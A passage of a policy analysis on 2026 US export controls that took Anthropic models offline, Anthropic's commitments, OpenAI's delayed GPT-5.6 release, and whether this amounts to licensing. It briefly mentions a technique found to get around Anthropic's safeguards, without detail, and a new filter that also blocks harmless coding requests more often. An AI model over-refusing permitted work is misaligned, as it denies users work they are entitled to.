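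Instead, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It had a clear injury because it had lost a product it had a contract to use. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution. The controls ended a week after Legion filed, which probably left the judge little to decide.

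According to Tech Jacks Solutions, House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to demand his legal justification. At the July hearing, held two weeks after the models came back, Democrats complained about policy made through private letters to single companies. Kessler said that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, contrary to what press reports had suggested.

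### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new safety filter and reports that it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they found even the old safeguards that strong, it is even less clear why the public had to wait until June 30.

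Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
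- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, but stopping could now bring back the license requirement. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Lutnick's June 30 letter cited the company's commitments as a basis for lifting the controls, including a commitment to work with the government on how to release "current and future models". He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

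### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

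As far as the public record shows, OpenAI received no letter threatening penalties. The government's request still went further than the June 2 order, which covers early government access and the choice of partners but leaves the public release date to the developer. The government also made the request while officials were designing the voluntary framework.

OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Neither side published the tests that GPT-5.6 had to pass, if there were any.

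### Is this a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a license in all but name. The think tank says Trump now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It warns that he could favor a company his family had invested in, or give one political party a new model before an election, and keep the decision secret. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

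The think tank calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June 2 order. The controls contradict the order's spirit, but the order's disclaimer covers only one section. The claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is plausible, but it is inferred from timing.

Kessler's answer to a congressman makes it hard to believe the administration's account that the June order remains voluntary and that the controls were a response to one specific risk. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick also announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and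 approve Fable 5".

Even so, this power differs somewhat from licensing. A developer that needs a license breaks the law by releasing a product without one, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 lawfully and had to take it offline three days later. The letter also restricted only foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The government has shown that it can recall a model, and it uses the fear of a recall to get developers to seek permission before release. For a global company, the effect may be much the same as a license requirement. But the power depends on a doubtful reading of export law, and a developer willing to stay offline while it sued might win.

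### From the August framework to December

Officials kept the August framework secret, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu complained on October 9 that there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She also objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centers check the assessments, with agencies keeping the final decision. These checks would take time, which could be a problem in an emergency.

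Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give Congress a larger role. The Center for American Progress describes them as early attempts to address some of these problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a decision like Lutnick's would rest on a power that Congress had clearly granted, with a stated condition for using it. Neither bill had become law by the November midterm elections.

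The White House accord of September 29 relies instead on the companies' own controls and auditors. It gives the government no veto over a release, but it leaves in place the export powers that Lutnick used. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". A president can't create legal powers by announcing a task force, so any power it has to hold back or release a model would have to come from existing law.

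### Adding the check and taking it away

| Measure | Imposing the controls | Removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours from the letter to the shutdown | 14 days for listed partners, 18 for everyone else |
| Legal form | Letter to one company, citing export law | Two more letters |
| Resistance | Questions from Congress and one customer's lawsuit | No known legal challenge |
| Duration | 18 days | Until the department decides to impose them again |

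The government can act within 72 hours when it wants to stop a release. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, says Fable 5 went offline within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint. Removing the controls took two weeks, mainly because officials and Anthropic were negotiating, not because the procedure required that long.

Kessler's testimony suggests why a letter is the quickest way to remove such a check. If Anthropic had applied for a license, the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have had to review the application. Lutnick avoided that review by writing that a license was no longer required. In the 72-hour case, if only such a license requirement kept the model from the utilities, he could send a letter with a list of utilities attached on the first afternoon. The June 26 letter did nearly the same thing when it released a model with strong cyber skills to organizations that defend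 critical infrastructure.

Such a letter would also be harder to challenge than the original controls, because few people would have standing and it too would be exempt from ordinary judicial review.

This discretion covers only checks that the secretary created under his own authority. If a statute required the 30-day evaluation, that requirement would remain in force even if the secretary withdrew an export control.

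Anthropic's promises look like a partial ratchet in government control over developers. The license requirement is gone, but officials could repeat their threat, they have closer access to Anthropic's future models, and OpenAI waited for their approval. Part of this would probably have happened anyway, because the June 2 order already asked developers for early access. The remaining increase in control is modest, and there are only a few months of evidence that it will last. The next administration could ignore the promises or enforce them more strictly.

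More government control does not guarantee more testing. The officials who made OpenAI wait could let the next model through without delay, and the public might not notice. While the framework stays secret, people outside the government and the companies don't know which tests are required, so they can't tell whether a model like GPT-5.6 passed them or officials waived them.
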